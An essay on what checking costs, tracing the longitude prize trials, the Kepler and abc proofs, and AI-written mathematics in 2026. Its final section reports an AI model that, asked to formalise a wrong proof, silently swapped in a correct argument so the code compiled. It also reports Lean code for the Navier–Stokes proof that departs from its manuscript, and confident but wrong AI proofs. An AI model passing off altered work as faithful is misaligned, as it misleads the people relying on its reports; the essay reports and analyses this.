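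The Harrisons had not declared this rate to the officials before the voyage. If a watch's owner can choose the rate afterwards, any watch can pass. The owner of a watch that arrives ten minutes slow after 81 days can explain away the whole error by saying that it loses 7.4 seconds a day. Declaring the rate beforehand turns the watch's reading into a prediction that can fail. Even if the nine-day measurement was honest, it was a weak basis for a correction, since an error of a quarter of a second a day would change the final result by 20 seconds.

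The trial's second weakness was that measuring the watch's error in Jamaica required knowing Jamaica's true longitude. Ocean Navigator found charts and manuals of the period that were off by as much as 60 seconds of time. Jonathan Betts, a curator at the National Maritime Museum, told the magazine that without a rate the trial was "next to useless". The Board advanced Harrison £2,500, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, and insisted on another trial. Harrison complained that the commissioners wouldn't let him name anyone to check their calculations, and that he didn't see the calculations until three years later.

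### Barbados and the new conditions

For the second trial, the Board paid for a better check. It sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne to Barbados ahead of the watch to find the island's longitude from eclipses of Jupiter's moons, while another astronomer made matching observations at Portsmouth. Maskelyne favoured a rival method, which uses the Moon's distance from the Sun or a star as a clock, and William Harrison confronted him about this in Barbados. As a compromise, Maskelyne and his colleague Charles Green observed on alternate days, in front of the captain and three other witnesses, according to Alexi Baker's introduction to Maskelyne's observation book in the *Papers of Nevil Maskelyne*.

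H4's error at Barbados was 39.2 seconds (38.4 according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia). Four seconds of time correspond to one arcminute of longitude, so the error was 9.8 arcminutes, or about 9.5 nautical miles at the island's latitude of 13 degrees. That was less than a third of the error allowed. The astronomers' figure for the island's longitude was out by 8.77 miles, according to HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies*, so the reference was about as inaccurate as the watch seemed to be. But even if the two errors added up, the total would be about 18 miles, still within the limit, so the check was accurate enough to show that the watch had passed.

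The Board agreed in February 1765 that the watch had met the strictest limit. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, the Board still recommended paying £10,000 only after Harrison explained how the watch worked, and the other £10,000, minus earlier payments, only after other makers showed they could make similar watches. Parliament made these conditions law on 10 May 1765.

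One reason for caution was that H4 might have succeeded by luck. A watch that stays within the limit on only 30% of voyages still has a 9% chance of passing two trials. Further voyages could have removed that doubt, but they could not have shown that anyone else could build the watch, and one watch can guide only one ship. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* notes that the 1714 Act required a method "practicable and useful at sea", and the Board could reasonably doubt that a single expensive watch qualified.

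Harrison replied by asking why Parliament had specified a test at all if the commissioners could always order more. He also said that before the Barbados voyage the Board's president had assured William that a watch within the limits would certainly earn the reward.

In August 1765 Harrison took the watch apart in front of Maskelyne and six other people, and that autumn he was able to collect the rest of the first £10,000. To get the second half, he had to make more watches and prove them to the commissioners' satisfaction, but the new law didn't specify the number of watches or the kind of trial. By Harrison's account, the Board took seven months to choose a number and another eleven to propose a trial of ten months at Greenwich and two on a ship off the English coast. The Board still didn't promise to pay him if the watches passed.

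### The Greenwich trial and the copies

Meanwhile Maskelyne, now Astronomer Royal, tested H4 at Greenwich from May 1766 to March 1767. He found that it gained nearly 20 seconds a day at first, and concluded that nobody could depend on it to keep the longitude within half a degree for more than a fortnight. Harrison answered that he had altered the rate while the watch was in pieces, and that Maskelyne should have measured the new rate before judging the watch.

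The size of the error depended heavily on the rate used to correct the watch. In one six-week period the watch gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, an error of almost three degrees of longitude if uncorrected. Correcting for a gain of 16.9 seconds a day left no error at the end, but Harrison had calculated that rate from the same six weeks, so this result was guaranteed. He also offered the average rate over most of the trial, which no navigator could have known at the start of a voyage.

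Harrison also distrusted the trial. Katy Barrett, introducing the trial records in Maskelyne's papers, describes a double-locked box and the certificates that a representative of the Royal Hospital signed every day. Harrison said that a bent nail could open the locks and that nobody was checking the observatory clock against which Maskelyne compared the watch. He added that the watch had sat under glass in a sunny window while the thermometer hung in the shade. Some of these complaints may be unfair, but the Board had made them hard to dismiss by giving the test to Maskelyne, who favoured the rival method.

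The Board also hired the watchmaker Larcum Kendall to copy H4. Harrison objected that Kendall would be paid in advance and would not be answerable for whether the copy worked, so Kendall's contract was closer to a grant than to a prize. Kendall still made a good watch, which James Cook took to the Pacific. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, describes how Cook's expeditions used the watch together with observations of the Moon, which they occasionally relied on to reset it.

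Kendall's success showed that another skilled maker could build the watch, though the price remained a problem. Harrison guessed that copies would cost about £100 each within a few years, but Royal Museums Greenwich says that such timekeepers were very expensive at first and spread more widely only in the early 1800s, after other makers had simplified the design.

Harrison finally got most of the remaining money by bypassing the Board. He and his son appealed to King George III, who had another of their watches tested, according to the Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude*. In June 1773 Parliament granted Harrison a further £8,750. The Yorkshire Almanac's *Parliament belatedly awards John Harrison part of the prize due to him* reprints the *Annual Register* entry that records the sum.

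| Date | Check or decision | Payment to Harrison |
|---|---|---|
| 1736–37 | First clock, H1, sails to Lisbon and back | £500 agreed, half of it in advance |
| 1761–62 | H4 sails to Jamaica; no declared rate | £2,500 advance |
| 1764 | H4 sails to Barbados and passes | None in full settlement |
| 1765 | New Act; Harrison explains the watch | Rest of the first £10,000 |
| 1766–67 | H4 spends ten months at Greenwich | None |
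| 1773 | Appeal to the King and Parliament | £8,750 |

### What the checks cost

Harrison dated the start of his work on a sea clock to 1726 and thought H4 ready for its final trial in late 1760, so producing the solution took about 34 years. Testing it took about 14 months, counting the outward voyages to Jamaica and Barbados and the ten months at Greenwich. However, eleven and a half years passed between the first of these trials and the last payment. Most of that time was spent arguing about what the tests had shown, changing the law and waiting for the next trial.

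The money is harder to compare. Royal Museums Greenwich's *List of monies paid to John Harrison*, a note from 1762, gives a total of £6,550, whereas Oikofuge's *Two books about longitude* counts £3,250 in interim awards over 24 years. The two totals probably include different payments. Maskelyne received £300 plus expenses for the Barbados voyage, and the £300 is about 5% of the first total and 9% of the second. This leaves out the ships, the other observers and the Board's time, so the true cost of checking was a larger share, but the sea trial was still much cheaper than the research.

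The Board also spread the cost of the voyage by testing several candidates on it. Maskelyne tested new tables of the Moon's motion and a chair that Christopher Irwin had designed to steady an astronomer at sea. The Board had given Irwin £500 in 1762, but the voyage ended his hopes of a reward.

### Was the Board obstructive?

In the popular version of the story, which the AIP associates with Dava Sobel's 1995 bestseller *Longitude*, snobbish officials cheated Harrison, a lone genius. The Naval Historical Society of Australia also sides with Harrison, arguing that he had already earned the full £20,000 when the Board insisted on a second trial.

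Historians who have worked through the Board's archive are more sympathetic to it. Baker points out that the commissioners supported Harrison for decades with few questions, and became stricter when they had to consider whether his clocks were dependable and whether others could afford to copy them. In their 2025 history of the Board (which includes the chapter *The Birth of the Board of Longitude*), Baker, Dunn and colleagues trace the quarrel to disagreements over testing, disclosure and replication, and to accusations of self-interest. The Board also had reason to be suspicious because longitude attracted so many cranks and frauds that people compared it to perpetual motion.

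The Board was right to doubt the Jamaica trial and right about what it still needed to know, but its treatment of Harrison was much less defensible. It added vague conditions after he had passed the test, then took a year and a half to explain them. Harrison noted that the lunar method had already cost the public at least £6,600 without a proper trial.

### Paying for results or paying for effort

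A funder has to judge a grant proposal and the researcher before the work starts, but can award a prize after seeing the result. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) argue that grants may suit research best when success is hard to specify. A prize can work when success is clear. The Wolfskehl Prize, for example, was offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Andrew Wiles collected it in 1997. Carnehl and colleagues found no formal economic analysis that compares grants with the alternatives, so the case for either is still fairly rough.

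Suppose an attempt costs a team $100,000 and has a 20% chance of success. A prize has to be at least $500,000 to make the attempt worthwhile, and a funder who pays for attempts through grants should also expect to spend $500,000 per success, before the cost of checking. The prize is the better choice if researchers know more than the funder does about who is likely to succeed, because teams with poor chances will stay away and the funder pays nothing for failures.

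That advantage shrinks if researchers don't trust the check. If they expect the funder to reject half of all correct answers, the prize must be $1 million to attract the same team. If they expect to wait twelve years for the money, the prize must be about $713,000 at 3% interest. A prize therefore costs less to offer when people can agree beforehand on what counts as success and check it quickly afterwards.

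The longitude reward would probably have failed as a pure prize, because Harrison needed money long before he had a winning watch. In 1737, after his first clock's voyage to Lisbon, the commissioners agreed to pay him £500. According to History Today's *Longitude*, new documents suggest that the clock's error on the way to Lisbon was far above what a prize trial would have allowed, although it did better on the way home. A strict judge would therefore have given him nothing. The commissioners' staged payments kept him working, and the large reward gave him a reason to aim for a standard that his early clocks couldn't meet.

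Parliament could have prevented much of the later quarrel by requiring a declared rate and a second watch from another maker. But in 1714 nobody knew whether the solution would be a clock, a set of astronomical tables or something else, and a declared rate makes sense only for a clock. Even when the goal is clear, a funder may not know which tests to require until someone proposes a solution.

### The Clay rules

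The Clay Mathematics Institute leaves most of the checking for its Millennium Prizes to other people. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems. A solution must first appear in a refereed publication of worldwide standing, or another outlet that the Institute accepts. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. To judge acceptance, the Institute may consider how other researchers discuss the work in papers and at conferences, and whether it has won awards.

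The Institute decides only then whether to examine the solution in detail. If it does, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field. It accepts no direct submissions because it assumes that a plausible solution will be impossible to miss, though large numbers of AI-written claims could make that less true. This leaves the Institute with little checking to do, because journals, referees and other mathematicians reject most wrong proofs.

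The Clay Mathematics Institute keeps at least as much discretion as the Board of Longitude claimed. It alone decides what counts as general acceptance, its deliberations are secret for up to fifty years unless it agrees to release them, and it owes unsuccessful authors no explanation. Harrison would have objected to these rules, but he could have read them before he started work. They also let the Institute award nothing if it can't decide whether a solution is correct, in which case it will reconsider only if new information comes to light and another two years pass.

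## The Kepler and abc proofs, which refereeing did not settle

The Clay Mathematics Institute can leave the checking to others because checking a proof usually takes few resources. A written proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs, so a referee needs no laboratory and doesn't have to wait for an outcome. Two proofs of famous conjectures were exceptions. Twelve referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture but could not certify it, and a further project, which took about 20 years of labour, settled the question in 2014. Shinichi Mochizuki's 2012 proof of the abc conjecture passed refereeing, but most specialists don't accept it.

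### Packing balls

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs. The balls in that arrangement fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Some other arrangements are equally dense.

This is hard to prove because there are infinitely many arrangements to rule out. Hales (2024) explains in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that he and his graduate student Sam Ferguson divided space into cells around the balls, which turned the problem into one about a single ball and its near neighbours. They represented each possible layout of neighbours as a network of points and lines, and had a computer list every network that a counterexample could have. The original list had more than 5,000 networks, and for each one they had to show that no actual arrangement of balls with that network could exceed Kepler's limit.

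The computer did this by finding contradictions among the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose *x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15, *x* + *y* ≤ 6, *x* ≥ 5 and *y* ≥ 0. Multiplying the first condition by 0.7 and adding it to the second gives 1.7*x* + 0.006*y* ≤ 8.205. But *x* ≥ 5 and *y* ≥ 0, so the left side is at least 8.5, and no such *x* and *y* exist. The multiplier 0.7 is a certificate, as the factors 83 and 97 are for 8051.

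Other parts of the proof had no such short certificates. The proof relied on about a thousand inequalities that must hold at every point of a range, with up to six quantities varying at once. Testing sample points can't prove such a claim, so the programs calculated with whole intervals. Suppose the claim is that *x* − arctan *x* is positive for every *x* from 1 to 2. A crude calculation places the result between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't rule out negative values. A more careful one places it between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves the claim. When the careful bounds were still too loose, the program split the range and tried again. A referee could follow this method, but nobody could repeat all the calculations by hand.

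### What the referees could certify

Hales had hoped for quick publication because the conjecture had a history of false claims. The Berkeley professor Wu-Yi Hsiang had announced a proof around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to it during a heated debate.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned a dozen referees instead of the usual one to three, according to the National Academies. The Hungarian mathematician Gábor Fejes Tóth led them. The referees had to establish that the programs did what the proof needed, which they couldn't do just by rerunning them.

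The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias wrote that the referees checked many specific claims in detail and found them essentially correct in every case. They were convinced that the approach worked, but according to *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, from Cambridge University Press, they didn't have the time or energy to verify everything. According to the University of Pittsburgh, where Hales works, they were only 99% certain. Hales recalls that they became exhausted and quit. The full proof came out in 2006, nearly eight years after he submitted it, still without complete certification.

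Spot checks can't justify a much stronger verdict, because one bad step can ruin a proof. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, referees who check 900 of them at random still have a 10% chance of missing it. The referees did miss an error in one of the hardest parts of the text.

### The Flyspeck project

In January 2003, Hales announced a project to write a formal proof, one written in a language that lets a computer check every step. He called it Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of the Kepler conjecture", and admits that he started it out of frustration, to bypass the referees. The team mainly used HOL Light, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs and helps people write them.

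A formal proof is easy to divide among many people. The Flyspeck team broke the argument into lemmas, or intermediate results, each with an exact statement. Anyone anywhere could prove a lemma, and nobody had to trust that person's competence because a computer checked the proof. Groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh did most of the work, along with independent contributors. The project also produced five doctoral theses. The loose organisation caused some trouble, and at one point the team had to reconcile three slightly different libraries for handling lists.

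Much of the work went into rewriting the proof. As Hales made the text more precise, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space, which shortened the text but required longer computer calculations. Until near the end, Hales found each week that improving the mathematics would advance the project more than formalising what he already had.

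The team finished in 2014 with about half a million lines of code, having corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the original text, and members of the project published a correction in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The team also found a bug in the program that listed the networks, but the original calculation had never triggered it. None of the errors overturned Hales's conclusion.

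Hales worked on the original proof full time from January 1994 to August 1998, and Ferguson joined him for much of that period. Together they probably spent about eight person-years on it. Hales estimates that Flyspeck took 20, so the verification ratio was about 2.5, even without counting the referees' time. This figure is rough because some of the 20 person-years went into a better proof and into software that other projects now use.

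Checking the proof again takes much less work. A laptop can verify the main part in about five hours. The inequalities take about 5,000 processor-hours, which was less than a week on the 32 processors the team used. Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated that calculation in October 2014 and got identical results.

### What a formal proof certifies

HOL Light accepts a theorem only if it follows from three axioms by ten basic rules of inference. A small program called the kernel applies these rules, and the rest of the software can produce theorems only through it. The kernel is only a few hundred lines long, so experts can examine it closely. Anyone who trusts it doesn't have to trust the half-million lines of proof or the people who wrote them.

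A person still has to check the statement of the theorem. Flyspeck's formal statement represents balls of radius 1 by their centres, so a packing is any set of points at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every packing there is a number *c* such that a sphere of any radius *r* ≥ 1 contains at most π*r*³/√18 + *cr*² of the points. Dividing the number of points by *r*³ gives roughly the share of the sphere that the balls fill, which is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. As *r* grows, *c*/*r* approaches zero, which leaves Kepler's 74%.

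The kernel can't confirm that this is what Kepler meant. If somebody had mistyped the definition of a packing so that no set of points satisfied it, the theorem would have been true simply because there were no packings, and the kernel would have accepted it. To guard against such mistakes, Hales and colleagues added a separate theorem showing that their definitions of distance, pi, square roots and so on behave as expected. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain the proof assistant Lean and its main library likewise certified both the statement and the proof when they endorsed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

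For Flyspeck, one group used a different proof assistant, Isabelle, to prove that the list of networks was complete, and the team translated that result into HOL Light by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. An auditor has to compare the two versions, and should also check that nobody has slipped in extra axioms.

Kernels can contain bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because its kernel lacked a necessary check. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the file also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. His team produced a fix within an hour of the bug report. Checking a proof with two independent kernels is still good protection,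 but only if users keep both up to date.

A formal proof also doesn't show that the published argument behind it was correct. Flyspeck verified a rewritten proof, so the 1998 version may have contained errors. Similarly, Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that some intermediate results in an AI-written formal proof are narrower than those in the papers it follows or use different definitions, although Asher found no mathematical error in the formal proof or the papers.

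### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about sums *a* + *b* = *c* of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *d* is larger than *c*. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is 30. But for 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6, smaller than *c*.

There are infinitely many sums in which *c* is larger than *d*, but the conjecture is that, for any fixed power above 1, *c* is larger than *d* raised to that power in only finitely many. With the power 1.1, the sum 1 + 8 = 9 is one of these, because *d* is 6, and 6 to the power 1.1 is about 7.2. The sum 5 + 27 = 32 isn't, because *d* is 30, and 30 to the power 1.1 is about 42.

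In August 2012, Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released four papers in which he claimed to prove the conjecture using a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory. The papers run to about 720 pages in print, use a great deal of new terminology, and depend on his large body of earlier work. Project LANA (2026), an international group examining the proof, describes years of seminars and surveys, with workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford from 2015. Many outside experts still couldn't tell which points they needed to check to be sure of the result.

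Within three months, the mathematician and blogger Cathy O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that they have no duty to try to understand it.

### The disputed step

Mochizuki's theory links copies of mathematical structures that agree only in part. LANA illustrates this with the integers and the polynomials with coefficients modulo 3, where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. In both systems, everything except zero is a product of primes, times 1 or −1, and there are infinitely many primes. The primes can therefore be paired up so that all products match. The sums won't match, because 1 + 1 + 1 isn't 0 in the integers. Anyone who uses such a pairing must keep track of which system each element belongs to, and can carry over only conclusions that depend on multiplication alone. According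 to LANA, this toy example leaves out important parts of the real theory.

The dispute is about one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) dates the first public suggestion of a gap there to December 2017, when Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians in the field, commented on a blog. Brian Conrad replied that three people had written to him independently about the same step after he published an account of the Oxford workshop in 2015.

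In March 2018, Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then argued in a report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, that the proof uses several copies of the number line, and that identifying these copies consistently introduces a scaling factor. The factor is the average of 1², 2², 3² and so on up to some limit, so with 11 terms it is 46. Allowing for a factor of that size would make the final inequality too weak to prove the conjecture, and they thought no small change could fix the proof.

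Mochizuki replied that they had merged objects that have to stay separate in his theory. In his account, the proof calculates the size of one object in two ways within a single copy, without comparing sizes between copies. The inequality follows because both calculations describe the same object.

The journal *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* announced in 2020 that it had accepted Mochizuki's papers, and published them in 2021. He works at that institute and was the journal's editor-in-chief, as *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) points out. The blog post *Latest on abc* called it unheard of for a major journal to publish such a proof while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. A referee's verdict saves other people the work of checking a proof only if they trust the verdict, and critics had already identified the step they doubted.

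In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered $1 million for a peer-reviewed paper that demonstrates an essential flaw in the theory. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, the mathematician Kirti Joshi (2025) claims that Mochizuki's proof was incomplete, that Scholze and Stix's objections fail, and that his own papers repair the proof. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reported in 2026 that most of the field still considers the conjecture open.

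### The attempt at a formal proof

Project LANA began preparing in 2023 to test the disputed step in Lean. Its core members include Hoshi; Kiran Kedlaya, who had spent years trying to verify Mochizuki's work; and two mathematicians who had led the formalisation of a difficult proof by Scholze. More than ten people, including younger members, took part in intensive meetings in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States.

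By February 2026, members of Project LANA had reduced the problem to whether two constructions give the same result. One measures an object directly, and the other reconstructs the measurement from partial information, with some freedom in how to do it. Mochizuki's argument needs at least one of those choices to make the two agree. The members believe the abc conjecture would follow from a proof of this, but they have no proof and can't find a complete one in the paper.

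In its July 2026 report, LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that their copies of the number line fail to match and that correcting for the factor would make the result useless, but it doubts that Mochizuki's argument has to identify the copies in that way. Many members, though not all, think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalise. The group hasn't decided whether the missing step is a real gap or something its members have failed to understand.

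Mochizuki has also taken up Lean. His *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification, and includes skeletal code for the disputed step. LANA regards its exchange of code with his group as real progress, but the code still contains many "black boxes", parts assumed without proof.

### Why labour settled one dispute

Nobody seriously disagreed about what would count as checking the Kepler proof, but there was too much for twelve volunteers to check. Once the Flyspeck team had written down the lemmas, each one they proved brought the project closer to completion, so a funder could reasonably expect more money to produce a verdict sooner.

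More readers of the same kind wouldn't have helped much with abc. People who accept the proof say that its critics haven't understood it, and the critics say that the crucial step has no valid argument. A new reader who studies the theory for a year can only join one of the two sides. Formalisation differs because it requires both sides to state exactly which objects they are treating as equal. So far it has made the disagreement much more precise without resolving it.

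| | Kepler conjecture | abc conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the proof | About eight years of labour, 1994–98 | Four papers of about 720 pages, plus earlier work; labour unknown |
| Checking it | Twelve referees for several years, then about 20 years of labour | Journal referees, workshops, the 2018 visit and LANA |
| Time from announcement to an accepted verdict | 16 years | No verdict after 14 years |
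| Who paid for the later checks | The US National Science Foundation, Microsoft, the William Benter Foundation, universities and institutes | Kawakami and the organisations behind ZEN University in Japan, which hosts LANA |

### Who should have paid, and when

Removing doubt about one theorem is a weak justification for Flyspeck. If the referees were right to be 99% certain, a perfect check was worth only 1% of the loss from relying on a wrong proof, and little of practical importance depended on the proof. A better justification is that the project greatly expanded HOL Light's library of geometry and analysis, and that an inequality from the revised proof settled two other open problems. Since many later projects benefit from such tools, a public funder was a more suitable source of money than Hales or the journal.

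The National Science Foundation began supporting the formalisation of the text in 2008, ten years after the announcement. Earlier funding might have saved some labour. Hales says one should never try to verify code that wasn't written with verification in mind, and his team had to do this with an old Java program after translating it three times. But much of the necessary software didn't exist in the 1990s, so Hales couldn't have supplied a formal proof with his original one at any reasonable price.

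The work of checking the abc proof fell first on readers, who had to learn the whole theory before they could judge it. Kawakami's prize leaves much of that work to them, since a critic must master the theory, find a flaw and get the result through peer review. The prize may also be hard to win if the proof is missing an argument, because it is easier to show that a statement is false than to show that nobody could ever prove it.

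Requiring a formal proof would shift most of the work of checking to the author, who knows the argument best. Readers would then have to check only the statement and the software. In 1998 this rule would have kept a correct result out of print for 16 years, but formalisation now takes much less work. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Anthropic's AI system wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, but that system had a complete and widely accepted proof to follow. According to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026), formalising Mochizuki's theory requires a deep understanding of it, and nobody can formalise a step that has no known proof.

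A narrower requirement would have been more practical. Once several experts had independently questioned Corollary 3.12, the journal could have asked Mochizuki to state exactly which two calculations he was equating and to prove that one equality, taking the rest of the theory for granted. Even without Lean, this would have taken much less work than having strangers read 720 pages. The journal had a good opportunity to ask in 2018, three years before it published the papers.

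## Mathematics written by AI in 2026

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took more than a decade to write. In September 2026, an AI system took 17 hours to write a formal proof of a new theorem about fluids. AI systems produced research mathematics quickly several times that year, and each time mathematicians had to work out what the computer had checked and what they still had to check themselves.

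### Ten lemmas in February

On 5 February, 11 mathematicians released First Proof, a test for AI systems consisting of ten lemmas. They had proofs of all ten but kept them encrypted until 14 February. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the language models in the team's own trials wrote a confident proof of every lemma, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two lemmas already existed.

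OpenAI spent a week on the same problems, using an unreleased model and feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that six of the ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that solutions to these problems are hard to verify without expert review.

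If two proofs in ten are right, an expert has to read five on average to find a good one, and can't sort them by tone because the wrong ones also sound confident. The First Proof team planned a second round with tighter controls.

### The unit distance result

In May, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture is about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square have four such pairs, and leaning the square over into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles adds a fifth. Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed power above 1, the number of pairs stays below *n* raised to that power once *n* is large enough.

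Outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper about the result. Jacob Tsimerman, a professor who had once tried to disprove the conjecture himself, told reporters he was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. By the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five later papers by other people that grew out of the disproof. In one, Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov showed that another well-known conjecture fails for real numbers. These papers are good evidence that people understood the argument, because it is hard to adapt a method without knowing how it works.

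Days after the May announcement, Google DeepMind claimed that its system AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, slightly above the success rate Tao had quoted. Hundreds of mathematicians then signed the Leiden Declaration, a statement about the risks of AI to their subject. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* quotes Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, who warned that wrong drafts are easy to produce and that errors spread when new results build on them.

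### Ten results and their certificates

The ten results that OpenAI published at the start of August each came with a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI put the total cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000, or $200 per result. In a blog post, Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 per result and noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had paid to attempt without solving. If the model failed on nine problems for every one it solved, the true cost of a result would be about ten times the published cost. Neither figure includes the time of the people who turned the arguments into nearly 250 pages of manuscript.

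Experts read the document over the following days, and some were unhappy with it. One result improves the limit on how densely balls can be packed in spaces of very high dimension. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the result's central argument had appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, whom OpenAI had not credited. Another result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give credit in the paper, but that the press release had left out the earlier work. OpenAI corrected the wording of its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

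Lean couldn't have caught any of this, because a borrowed argument is just as valid as an original one.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium problems asks whether, in a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth, the speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that other researchers had solved two Millennium problems, and set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones.

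OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents found a solution in 88 hours. In their proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, which forms a vortex that gets thinner and faster until the equations break down. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote and verified a Lean version of the proof in 17 hours. OpenAI published the code and a 166-page manuscript on 8 September.

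NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that the computing for the solution cost $6 million to $10 million. The estimate for all the problems OpenAI attempted in this effort is $15 million to $20 million, a fairer measure because it includes the failures. Neither estimate includes the years of human work that came first. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the solution relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, suspects that OpenAI or its agents benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped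 improve its models.

Few mathematicians think the theorem is wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that there seemed to be a consensus in its favour because the Lean code compiled. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, and Clay's rules would require publication and a two-year wait in any case.

Reading the manuscript has been much harder than running the code. Gómez-Serrano complained that the manuscript doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, and said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". James Maynard of Oxford said that mathematicians had found it very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof.

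### A manuscript that doesn't match its code

A month after the announcement, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code and the manuscript contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a simple example of how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model returned Lean code with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the code compiled. A user who checked only that it compiled would conclude that the original proof was right.

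A formal proof written by an AI system can differ from the text it is based on. The system drafts a Lean proof using the text as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the stated theorem, not whether it follows the text. The system therefore has to replace any wrong step to succeed, and it may also replace a correct step that is awkward to formalise with an easier one.

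Bastounis and colleagues describe two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof in detail. One concerns a lemma that builds a new function from a given one and bounds its first *m* derivatives. The manuscript's bound uses the first *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function, but the code's uses *m* + 5. The code's statement is weaker because it requires information about one more derivative. The other difference concerns a bound on an effect of pressure. The manuscript's bound depends on one measure of the flow, but the code's also depends on a second measure and is derived by a different method.

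The theorem may well still be true. Lean accepted a complete proof from the axioms using the code's version of the lemmas, and it would have rejected any step that needed the manuscript's stronger version. The functions in this lemma are also smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, so requiring one more may do no harm. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen himself thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked the proof in the code but not the one in the 166-page manuscript.

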